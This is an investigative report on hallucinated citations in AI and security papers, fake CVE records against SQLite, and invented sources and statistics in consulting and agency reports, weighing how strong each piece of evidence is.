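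GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53, or 1.1%, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, and Fortune (2026) reports that another AI conference, ICLR, has hired it to screen submissions. Yet its rate is lower than the one in *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026), which reports at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025, and the same rate at USENIX Security.

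At the rate Russinovich and colleagues report, one in twenty, about 22 of USENIX Security's 438 papers from 2025 contain hallucinated references, with at least 44 between them. Xu and colleagues found only 12 invalid citations there in six years. Russinovich and colleagues also count real titles with largely wrong author lists, which a title search can't detect. Even if such references made up 17 of every 30, as in computing education, about 19 completely invented references would remain from 2025 alone.

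Either Xu and colleagues missed many invented citations, or Russinovich and colleagues counted many real works as invented, or both. To look for missed cases, Xu and colleagues checked 400 citations that their program had accepted, and found none invalid. That sample is too small to be reassuring. If 0.75% of the accepted citations were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain none about one time in twenty, and the program would have missed about 16,000 invalid citations. Russinovich and colleagues rely on software that checks several databases and then the web, and they call the results "likely" hallucinations. According to *HALLMARK*, ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms when it used an automated checker on its 2026 submissions.

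| Audit | Papers | What counted | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable work or wrong details, checked by hand | 1.61% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Fabricated citation | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two likely hallucinated references | About 5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | Invented reference, checked by hand | 3.70% |
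| Denny and colleagues | Computing education symposium, 2026 | Provably false details, checked by hand | 2.3% |
| Retraction Watch, on the *Lancet* letter | Medical papers, early 2026 | Fabricated reference that had a PubMed identifier | 0.36% |

The hand-checked counts are best read as minimums, because checking by hand removes false alarms but can't find invented citations that the software missed. The 14% figure for arXiv is probably too high, because it assumes that invented citations don't cluster in the same papers. For AI and security conferences in 2025, most of the evidence fits a rate of 1 to 5%, more likely in the upper half of that range. All the audits that track the same venues over time show an increase, so the rate may well be higher for papers written in late 2026.

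### Security papers and guides

The audits give little support for a large difference between security and machine learning conferences in the rate of invalid citations. Xu and colleagues found nearly equal rates over six years, although the number of invalid citations grew faster at the AI conferences in 2025. Russinovich and colleagues found about the same rate at USENIX Security as at NeurIPS. Stringhini and Blackburn, however, write that the problem is less severe at security conferences. They also report that the chairs of USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in the first round (1.78%) for citing works that don't exist.

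Deciding that a work doesn't exist is hard even for specialists. Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write about earlier research on flaws in smart refrigerators. One of the references they list as nonexistent is "AVATAR: A Framework to Support Dynamic Security Analysis of Embedded Systems' Firmwares", which the model placed at ACM CCS in 2017. A paper with that title appeared at NDSS in 2014, by different authors. The model had attached false details to a real title, so an audit that checks only titles would pass a reference that two experts listed as nonexistent.

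The figures for security conferences cover the whole field, and nobody seems to have counted papers on AI security separately. Their rate of invented citations may be above average, because they mostly cite recent work, and models in the controlled tests invented citations to recent work most often.

No one seems to have published an audit of references in AI security guides, vendor reports or other non-academic material either. Zhao and colleagues expect higher rates outside science, where few texts go through editors and no index lists the sources. That is plausible, but their method would not transfer easily because they discarded references to non-academic sources, which make up most of a security guide's citations. A guide's links also break when a company reorganises its website, so a dead link is weak evidence that a model invented the page. An auditor could search web archives for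 an old copy, though archives miss many pages. The baseline would be harder to replace, because few guides to securing language models existed before November 2022.

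## Case reports of false vulnerability findings

To check a vulnerability report, someone has to read the source code, build the right version of the software and run the attack, whereas a program can look up a reference in seconds. This may be why most evidence about false reports comes from a few cases that somebody investigated. In the best documented case, false records about the database software SQLite entered official vulnerability lists in July 2026. MITRE withdrew the whole batch four days later, apparently including a record of a real flaw.

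### How the SQLite records spread

In late July 2026, someone used a new repository on the code-sharing site GitHub to post advisories claiming several dozen vulnerabilities. According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), many were about SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, including web browsers and phone apps. Others were about an audio library and LibRaw, a library for reading photo files.

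Several databases logged each change to CVE-2026-51302, one of the SQLite records. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that MITRE reserved the number on June 7 and published the record on July 27. The record described a use-after-free in SQLite 3.41. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which can crash the program or let an attacker run code. A remote attacker could supposedly trigger the use-after-free with a malicious database command.

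A severity score of 9.8 followed within a day, along with a label indicating that a proof of concept existed. According to *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an analysis from the security company JFrog, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) flagged the SQLite records as critical and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed. But CISA probably assigned the 9.8 alone, because the label follows CISA's own scheme for setting priorities and NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026), a page from July 27, shows no assessment by the database's staff.

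The nonexistent flaw received four severity scores in less than a week. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, raised the score to 10.0 because it decided that harm could spread beyond SQLite. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an entry in the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's vulnerability feed, included Red Hat's assessment early on July 29. It listed 21 Red Hat products and components as affected, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, a platform for running language models. Red Hat soon lowered its score to 7.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a copy of the record that kept the false description after MITRE withdrew the original, has a score of 7.5.

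The Dutch centre, NCSC-NL, also issued its own advisory on July 29, announcing that SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw and released updates. They had done neither, and the CVE record mentioned no fix, so the wording may have come from a template. The centre withdrew the advisory on August 3 and explained that a language model had very probably hallucinated the vulnerability.

Someone who knew the code could have stopped this a day earlier. On July 28, Red Hat's security team opened a ticket about CVE-2026-51298, another record from the batch, for Fedora, a free Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors. The package's maintainer closed the ticket in under five hours and called two of the records "completely bogus reports" (Nair, 2026, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*). Red Hat's critical rating for CVE-2026-51302 reached the Dutch feed about 11 hours after the ticket was closed.

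On July 29, SQLite's founder told users they could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake (Hipp, 2026, in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). JFrog published its tests the next day, and MITRE rejected the batch of CVEs on July 31.

### Checks against the source code

Berger took six of the advisories, built the SQLite versions they named, and ran each proof of concept with a tool that detects memory errors.

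| Record | Score | Error in the advisory | Proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | SQLite added the function only in 2025 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The claimed patch does not exist | Failed as an invalid command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and a memory allocation | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | SQLite 3.41 lacks the function | Stopped at malformed input |
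| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines are beyond the end of the file | Stopped at malformed input |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function takes two arguments, not one | Ran normally |

The source code is better evidence than the failed attacks. Three of the proofs of concept stopped before reaching the code in question, so they could not have triggered a flaw there even if one existed.

The advisory for CVE-2026-51296 placed the error at lines 3555 and 3575 of json.c, but that file has only 2,706 lines in SQLite 3.41.0. Berger found the function about 2,000 lines earlier than the advisory stated and found no memory error in it.

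The Fedora maintainer concluded that the line numbers probably came from SQLite's newest version, 3.53.4, where those lines do contain code that releases memory. But the function exits immediately after each release, so it can't use the memory afterwards. Whoever or whatever wrote the advisory had probably misread the current source code and then named an old version. This would also explain why two other advisories blamed functions that SQLite added after 3.41. Someone who noticed only the impossible line numbers might have corrected the version and kept the false claim.

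According to the advisory for CVE-2026-51303, SQLite left behind pointers to deleted data, and version 3.51.3 fixed the problem. Berger compared versions 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 and found no change to expr.c, the file that contains the deletion code. A developer could have put the fix in another file, but Berger also found no evidence that the data structures contained such pointers. The copy of the advisory in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51303* (2026) gives the vendor, product and version as "n/a", so the machine-readable fields did not identify SQLite.

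CVE-2026-51302 had a wrong mechanism as well as a missing function. According to the entry, sqlite3ReleaseTempReg released memory too early, but that function releases no memory. It returns a temporary slot's number to a list so that SQLite can reuse the slot. A writer who knew the function's name but not its code could easily make this mistake.

The Next Web added a smaller error by reporting that SQLite had added the missing function a year after version 3.41, the version it supposedly broke. The gap was more than two years, because Berger dates the function to mid-2025 and 3.41 came out before version 3.42, which SQLite released in May 2023.

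### The count of 54 out of 55

Berger writes that JFrog audited 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and found that 54 were completely fabricated and one contained a real bug. The article doesn't list the results or explain how JFrog did the audit. It documents six false records, and the Fedora ticket covers a seventh. Hipp wrote on July 29 that nobody he knew of had examined them all in detail, although a random sample contained no valid ones. The count is plausible, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm it.

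Berger doesn't say which advisory contained the real bug. The most likely candidate is CVE-2026-51235, a buffer overflow in LibRaw, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for an image. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51235 (GCVE-0-2026-51235)* (2026), MITRE withdrew this record along with the others, stating that further investigation showed it "was not a security issue". Yet Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51235* rates the flaw as important, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51235 LibRaw* (2026) lists updates on August 6 and 31. The related distributions AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux also released fixes.

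The patch is genuine. AlmaLinux's *Backport upstream commit 233ae06 to fix CVE-2026-51235 in LibRaw 0.21.1* shows that it came from the LibRaw project. It prevents errors in calculating image sizes and limits the dimensions of images in a rotated Fuji format. It changes different files from those in the CVE record, but the record attributes the bug to a function that rotates Fuji images. This fits Berger's description of a real bug with unverified details. If Berger meant some other advisory, the batch contained at least two real bugs and the count of 54 is too high.

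MITRE probably did not assess the records one by one before rejecting them. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026) shows that MITRE updated the LibRaw record at 14:33:57 and one of the SQLite records at 14:34:39, with identical wording. Anyone who relies on MITRE's list would now ignore a flaw that Red Hat considered important enough to fix.

### Whether a model wrote the records

The evidence that the SQLite records are false is much stronger than the evidence that a model wrote them. Anyone can download SQLite 3.41 and count the lines in json.c. Hipp, who wrote SQLite, called the records fictitious, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* reports that the company's own analysis found its products unaffected. SQLite's official list uses the label "Not a bug in SQLite" for all six records that Berger tested, but it refers readers to JFrog for the analysis, so it endorses those tests rather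 than adding another.

The evidence for machine authorship is the advisories' style and a result from GPTZero, a commercial detector, which classed them as machine-generated. Advisories follow a fixed pattern, which might mislead a detector. GPTZero's result also covered every advisory in the repository, presumably including the one with a real bug, so it could not separate the false reports from the true one even if it was right about authorship. Hipp adds that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, which concluded that they were "fabricated". That conclusion does not show that a machine wrote them, because a person can also fabricate a vulnerability.

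The wording in SQLite's list, that the records "appear to be AI hallucinations", is suitably cautious. Whoever ran the account may have believed a model's mistakes or may have intended to deceive.

### Weak points in the CVE process

False CVE records are older than today's language models. SQLite's list describes a record from 2021 as misinformation, and the project complains that people gain prestige, and sometimes money, from the number and severity of the CVEs they write. Models make false records easier to write. ChatGPT, for example, has produced plausible advisories for fake CVE numbers. Berger told The Next Web that producing a convincing fake now takes almost no effort, but checking it is as much work as ever.

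Organisations that assign CVE numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities. Many vendors do this for their own products, but MITRE handled the SQLite records. Anyone can use MITRE's public form to submit a description and propose a severity score, with no real identity check. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most others who assign numbers for software they don't make trust the submitter to have verified the flaw, because they often lack the money, software or details to reproduce it.

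Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database used to review each record by hand, which caught some bad ones. The database paused deep analysis in early 2024 after a surge in submissions, and The Next Web reported a backlog of more than 27,000 reports by the end of 2025. No step in the process now requires anyone to reproduce a bug.

MITRE had seven weeks between reserving the numbers and publishing the records, but Hipp says it never contacted SQLite's developers. Another participant in the same forum discussion argues that the CVE programme's rules required MITRE to do so. That participant also reports finding invented reference links in MITRE's records over several years, some pointing to unrelated websites, but gives no examples.

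Copying then made the false claim look well supported. By July 29, CVE-2026-51302 was in MITRE's list, the National Vulnerability Database, Red Hat's database and the Dutch feed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, repeated MITRE's description word for word. Red Hat rewrote the description and added an explanation of why the flaw was critical, which could easily be mistaken for an independent assessment. All these entries traced back to one GitHub page.

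Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix a fabricated flaw might search for a function that doesn't exist and change working code. He gives no example of this happening. But Red Hat's maintenance agent, Ymir, has already acted on one record from this batch by adapting the LibRaw patch for an older version. Ymir had a real patch from LibRaw's developers to work from, but an agent assigned to one of the SQLite records would have had no patch to copy and might have invented one.

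### Eleven reported flaws in eBPF

An August 2025 talk at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, is harder to judge. A security researcher presented vulnerabilities in eBPF, a component of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. The researcher had reported eleven flaws to a private mailing list that the security project Openwall runs for Linux distributors. When another list member asked the kernel's maintainers about the flaws, they answered that none was a security issue and that they had developed no fix. Openwall's founder, Solar Designer, quotes this answer in the message *Linux kernel* (2025) and examines the original report for signs of machine writing.

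The maintainers' answer leaves open whether some of the eleven bugs were real. The Stack (2025) explains that since about 2022, Linux has by default let only highly privileged users load eBPF programs. An error in eBPF might therefore be real without letting an attacker do anything new. Solar Designer wondered whether the reported problems made sense at all but, unlike Berger, did not publish a test of each one.

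The first clue was that the report gave precise success rates without evidence, ranging from 52% to 95% for attacks across many kernel versions and four types of processor. Its severity scores, however, contained careless errors. The report defined critical flaws as those with a CVSS score of 8.5 or more, although the real threshold is 9.0, and then listed flaws with scores of 7.5 and 8.2 as critical. It also put a flaw with a score of 6.8 in a group that started at 7.0. A model can easily produce both precise figures and errors like these. Solar Designer had noticed the errors earlier and put them down to sloppiness, but later thought that a sloppy person would not have been so precise elsewhere.

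All eleven scores were also different. At most 21 scores are possible between the lowest and the highest, and if each were equally likely, the probability of eleven different ones would be about 4%. Solar Designer says this probability is not unrealistically small and points out that real scores are not equally likely, so the lack of repeated scores is weak evidence.

The researcher promised in the slides to release a research framework by the end of August, but in late September the public repository contained only a licence, a description and a configuration file. This suggests that the work was missing, but it does not suggest that a model wrote the report.

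A person in a hurry could have produced any of these clues. Solar Designer wrote that the research was likely nonexistent, machine-generated or both, and left open whether the speaker was trolling or had run out of time. The Stack put this more firmly, saying the discussion had exposed the speaker's use of AI. The speaker did not answer The Stack's questions, but a source at the conference said the speaker had promised to release the code. The Stack also corrected its article because an expert it quoted had criticised something that was not in the talk's example code.

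Conference reviewers had little chance of catching the problem because they choose talks from proposals, often before slides exist, and don't normally test the findings.

### How common false reports are

In 2025, maintainers' estimates of the share of vulnerability reports that were machine-written junk varied widely. Solar Designer told The Stack that about two or three of the 59 reports sent to Openwall's list so far that year, or 3 to 5%, were time-wasters written by AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, estimated that such reports made up around 20% of submissions to curl's bug bounty programme. Unlike a mailing list, a bounty programme pays for valid reports, which gives people a reason to submit invented ones in the hope of being paid. Both figures are personal estimates that depend on guessing which reports came from a model.

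In January 2026, Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports, to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched ones. By April, he said curl was getting fewer worthless reports but so many serious ones, many of them good, that he spent hours a day on them.

SQLite also received a large number of machine-made reports that year, many of them correct. In May it opened a separate forum for them, which Hipp (2026) announced in *Forum split* as a way to keep the main forum for human users. The release notes for version 3.53.4 (SQLite, 2026) list fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs", which seems to mean that AI tools had found them. SQLite released that version on July 24, three days before MITRE published the false records. According to Voss in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, fewer reports were arriving by August, and they were increasingly insignificant.

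The timing suggests that where a report is sent matters more than whether a model helped write it. Reports on SQLite's forum reach people who know the code and can reject a false claim or fix a real bug. The false records went through MITRE, and SQLite's developers learned of them only after publication.

### Real flaws found with AI

A real bug may pose little danger. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in SQLite that 150 CPU-hours of conventional automated testing had missed. Voss notes that SQLite's developers fixed it the same day and that it never appeared in a release. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes another error, in SQLite's text search, which an LLM-based system found during a competition. That error let SQLite read slightly past the end of some data, but only within memory it had already allocated.

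SQLite's developers argue that most CVEs against their software describe real but harmless bugs. Nearly all of them assume an attacker who can already run any database command, and such an attacker can overload the database without a bug. A maintainer who rejects a report as "not a vulnerability" may therefore agree that the bug exists but consider it harmless.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 were far more serious. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Successful attacks soon showed that the flaws were real and not hallucinations. Within days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported.

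### Changes since the SQLite case

MITRE does not seem to have tightened its submission rules since July 2026. Hipp credits the removal of the false records to pressure from other organisations and says MITRE ignores SQLite's own complaints. A project can control CVE numbers for its software by becoming a numbering authority, as curl has done. When a forum user suggested this to Hipp, he replied that he already had enough process in his life.

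## Case reports of invented incidents, statistics and sources

Anyone who doubted the SQLite records could compare them with the source code. A story about a breach is harder to disprove, because outsiders can't inspect a company's systems and a denial proves little. The few published accounts of invented breaches also leave out the companies' names. Invented statistics and sources are easier to trace, and investigators have found them in reports from the largest consulting firms and from the EU's cybersecurity agency. These cases show how false claims get into reputable reports, but not how often this happens.

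### Breach stories without names

CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches* (April 2026), by Mary Catherine Sullivan and Brett Callow, describes three cases. In the first, a language model made up a data breach at a company and described it in detail. A reporter from a reputable outlet picked up the story and asked the company for comment, and within hours the company was drafting statements.

The second case began with a real breach that the company had dealt with years earlier. A news outlet redesigned its website, which gave its old articles new addresses and dates. AI-powered news aggregators then presented the breach as a developing story, and the company had to answer questions about it again. In the third case, a security publication reported that an email fraud had cost a UK company close to a billion pounds. The report included quotations, invented by a model, from a well-known researcher who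 had never spoken to the publication.

Only the first of these is an invented incident. The aggregators in the second case had a true article with a misleading date, and Sullivan and Callow don't say whether the email fraud in the third took place. The article's summary line, "No actual breaches", is therefore wrong about at least one case.

Sullivan and Callow work for FTI Consulting, which advises companies on communication during such crises, so they have a commercial reason to present invented breaches as a growing threat. They withhold most details because, they say, disclosure could cause harm. The editors say they confirmed the incidents "with the authors", which is much weaker than confirming them with the companies. Readers have no company, headline or date to look up, and can't tell how anyone established that a model wrote the story or the quotations.

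Sullivan and Callow also warn that a false breach could enter automated threat feeds, damage a company's risk scores, or give criminals a convincing pretext for phishing emails. All of this is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

### A $200 billion figure in EY's report

In December 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud and cyberattacks against loyalty schemes such as air miles. EY is one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, and the report credited two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's table of sources. GPTZero counted 16 of the 27 citations as hallucinated, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*.

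Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes the same 16 references as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages, a looser standard. GPTZero lists eight of the bad references. For four of them, the only reason it gives is that nothing exists at the link, but its later definition of a hallucinated citation excludes dead links. An employee checked the results by hand, so GPTZero may have better evidence that it did not publish.

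The evidence of invention is stronger for the references behind one prominent figure. On page 4, EY's report valued the global market in loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30 to 50% of points go unused. It cited a 2023 Forbes article called "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy", but GPTZero found no such article by the named writer. On page 10, the report gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would put the whole market between $400 billion and $667 billion. It cited a 2022 McKinsey report for this version, which doesn't exist either.

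GPTZero found the same McKinsey title in a blog post on Financial IT, a financial technology site, published six months before EY's report. The post also contained a nearly identical sentence about $200 billion in idle points. The matching sentence suggests that EY's writers, or a model they used, copied both from the blog, although two models could independently invent a title as generic as "Loyalty Economics Report". If they were copied, the false citation was already on the web, and a model with working search could have found it and reproduced it accurately.

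Some of the fraud statistics in EY's report have real origins but are given the wrong source or date. EY claimed that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and attributed the figure to one company on page 6 and another on page 11. GPTZero believes it comes from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. EY also reported an 89% rise in attacks, which it dated to the period since 2019 on page 6 but to 2018 to 2019 on page 11. A real fraud index partly supports the second version, so a reader who saw only page 6 would mistake a single year's growth for the trend since 2019.

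In *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports*, Stokel-Walker says he tried the Forbes link and found neither a page nor an archived copy. According to Computing, EY Canada removed the report and told the Financial Times that it had not prepared the report for a client. The company said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, but did not say whether anyone had used a model to write it.

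Information Age added another error by reporting that more than 70% of the citations were AI-generated and either made up or wrong, but 16 of 27 is 59%. The subject line of GPTZero's press release gave 72% as the share of the whole report that was AI-generated. The journalist probably applied that number to the citations, the same kind of mistake models make when they combine sources.

### KPMG's case studies of AI agents

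KPMG, another Big Four firm, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report concerns customer service rather than security, but KPMG presented it as evidence of what companies were already doing with AI agents. GPTZero found in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the second investigation in the series, that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources.

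GPTZero classed 16 of these 40 citations as hallucinations, but it names a likely real source for each of the 16, so the total does not mean that 40 sources were invented. The 16 had wrong titles, and often wrong authors or dates. GPTZero was unsure about 12 more and found the last 12 too vague to identify. Its categories are not clearly separated. A citation about Transport for London and one about the NHS both had a wrong title and author, but it classed the first as a hallucination and the second only as doubtful. Three of the five "accurate" citations also have a wrong author or year.

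GPTZero then judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two lists gives these counts:

| Verdict on the citation | Citations | Source supports claim | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Too vague to identify | 12 | not judged | not judged | not judged |

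Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinations". These numbers are too small to show that accurate citations supported their claims less often, but a reader who discarded every badly formed reference would also have discarded most of the well-supported claims.

The case study on Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, shows how a false claim can be based on a real source. KPMG wrote that Verbund used AI agents for real-time analysis as part of an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem", with details about household appliances and electric cars. The closest match for the citation is a press release about Verbund's venture capital arm investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that is developing an AI platform to manage energy for commercial and industrial customers. The press release does not mention AI agents, appliances or electric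 cars. A person or a tool had attributed the start-up's product to its investor and changed the product's users from businesses to households.

In another case study, the Japanese railway company JR East uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. The source seems to be a 2019 press release, which doesn't mention AI and came out years before such agents were on sale.

A claim can be true even if its source doesn't support it. Verbund, for example, might use agents that the press release left out. Denials from the organisations described are better evidence that a claim is false. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and the Financial Times verified the errors. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* adds that some of the agents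 did not exist or could not do what KPMG claimed. KPMG has taken the report off several websites.

The outside confirmation matters because GPTZero sells the software it used and ends its investigations by recommending that software. GPTZero admits that its citation checker produces more false alarms than misses, since it flags anything it can't verify online. GPTZero also treats its own detector's result as evidence that a model wrote the text. But the mismatch between KPMG's claims and the sources doesn't depend on the detector, and anyone can check it against the Verbund press release.

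### Evidence that a model was involved

In July 2026, GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East, including one on the cybersecurity of electric-vehicle charging. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that the charging report cited a nonexistent article in a transport journal, and that one of the report's links carried a tag naming ChatGPT as the source. The tag is good evidence that someone got the link from ChatGPT, though not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

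Only four citations in the four reports met GPTZero's definition of a hallucination. In most of the errors GPTZero describes, the source is real but doesn't support the claim. For instance, the charging report gives a figure of 60% for electric-vehicle owners in the US, but neither of the two sources it cites contains that figure. Another report claims that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the US and Australia use a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, but GPTZero found no evidence of this in the cited pages.

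eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says the Financial Times also verified these findings. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* reports that PwC Middle East replied that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" but did not explain the errors. The Decoder also doubts whether AI is the real cause.

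ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, admitted to using AI. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, noticed unconvincing passages and dead links in two of its reports from late 2025. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites Der Spiegel's count of 26 wrong footnotes out of 492 in one of them, or about 5%. Some of the dead links may once have worked, but one supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. A model that had learned both names could easily generate such an address, which could not have come from copying a real one.

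ENISA blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". Minor editing should not create new web addresses, so either the model changed links it should have left alone, or the staff used it for more than editing.

ENISA has since corrected its main annual report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). The change log at the end has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read only "References edited". Someone who had copied a footnote from the first edition would have to compare the editions to find out whether it had changed.

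### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan business school and two employees of the security company Safe Security released the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events, or 80.83%, to attackers who use AI.

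Siegel and colleagues listed eight groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups. The paper has no test for whether a particular attack used AI.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA overview |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA overview |
| ALPHV and BlackBasta | 344 | CISA overviews |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
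| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Notice of an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's article on AI-powered ransomware |

Going by the titles, only the FunkSec source is about a group that had already used AI. Elsewhere the paper cites a Microsoft article and a GitHub list for attackers' use of AI in general. But even proof that a group had once used a chatbot to write an email would not show that AI drove all its attacks. If only FunkSec's attacks counted as AI-driven, the share would be 2.6%.

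The total is also wrong. Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware events, but it exactly matches the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in another of the paper's tables. The well-known percentage is therefore the share of those attacks carried out by eight of the ten groups, excluding Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199). It leaves out every other ransomware group. The second table also describes all ten groups as "AI associated", so by the paper's own counting rule the percentage would have been 100%.

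Security researchers criticized the paper later in 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group uses AI, and that this was untrue of the many groups he monitors. He also objected that it described the Emotet malware as AI-driven, when he said Emotet had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, said he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method.

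The paper gives WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack. WannaCry spread by scanning for computers with a known Windows flaw and running the same attack on each, which is automation and needs no AI. The paper also presents automation as AI when describing other malware, so its wrong statistic rests on a wrong account of how the attacks worked.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel promised a new version and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. These claims are much weaker than the one in the title. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, and that critics saw a possible conflict of interest because Safe Security funded the collaboration and two MIT professors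 sat on one of its boards.

TechRadar and Techzine report that Google's AI search summary found no support for the figure. This adds little to the experts' objections, because the summary may just repeat them. By then, trade outlets had already passed on the figure, as SecureWorld did in *When Ransomware Meets AI*.

Nobody has established that a model wrote any of the paper. It describes the Clop ransomware twice in a row in almost the same words, as if someone had pasted in two drafts, but a person could have written both. The counting rule is also a shortcut that people can easily take without a model. As in the consulting reports, a precise statistic, a long reference list and a respected institution made a false claim look reliable. On the available evidence, people were responsible for the claim.

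### How incident databases admit entries

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both have entries on the KPMG report, but they compiled them differently. The AI Incident Database's editors write entries from submissions, normally only for incidents already reported elsewhere. *Incident 1563* (2026), the database's entry on the report, names its editor and links to three outside reports. Its title includes "allegedly", and the entry states that the extent of AI involvement remains "unconfirmed".

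One of the three reports is GPTZero's own investigation, and the other two are news articles about the errors it found, so they don't count as three independent confirmations. However, the Financial Times did check the errors.

The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources. Both the summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident are labelled "AI generated". The summary presents machine authorship as a finding, while GPTZero only suspected it. The explanation suggests a possible violation of intellectual property rights, which GPTZero had not alleged.

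The OECD monitor's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) stays closer to GPTZero's account than the monitor's entry on the invented domains Unit 42 reported did to its source, since that entry presented a risk as actual thefts. The monitor's error rate can't be estimated from a few entries. Its KPMG entry gives no accuracy figure for the monitor's summaries, only a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Comparing a random sample of summaries with the articles they summarise could measure their accuracy.

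Both databases rely on outside reports, so an invented AI failure could enter either one if a news site published it. An editor might notice that every article leads back to one doubtful source. An automatic system could detect this only if its developers had built in a check for it, and otherwise it may count several copies of a false story as strong coverage.

### Why these cases give no rate

GPTZero had scanned more than 3,000 consulting documents when it published the EY investigation, and had found six reports full of false citations and statistics, according to Stokel-Walker. That is about 0.2%, well below the 1 to 5% of AI and security papers that probably contain an invented reference. The two rates are not directly comparable, because GPTZero was looking for the most serious cases and was still working through its results, while the audits counted any paper with even one bad reference.

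The six known cases could be all of the bad reports in the collection or a small fraction of them. The rate is 0.2% if GPTZero found every bad report, but 10%, or 300 reports, if it found only one in 50. Estimating the rate would require checking every source in a random sample of reports, including sources that look fine.

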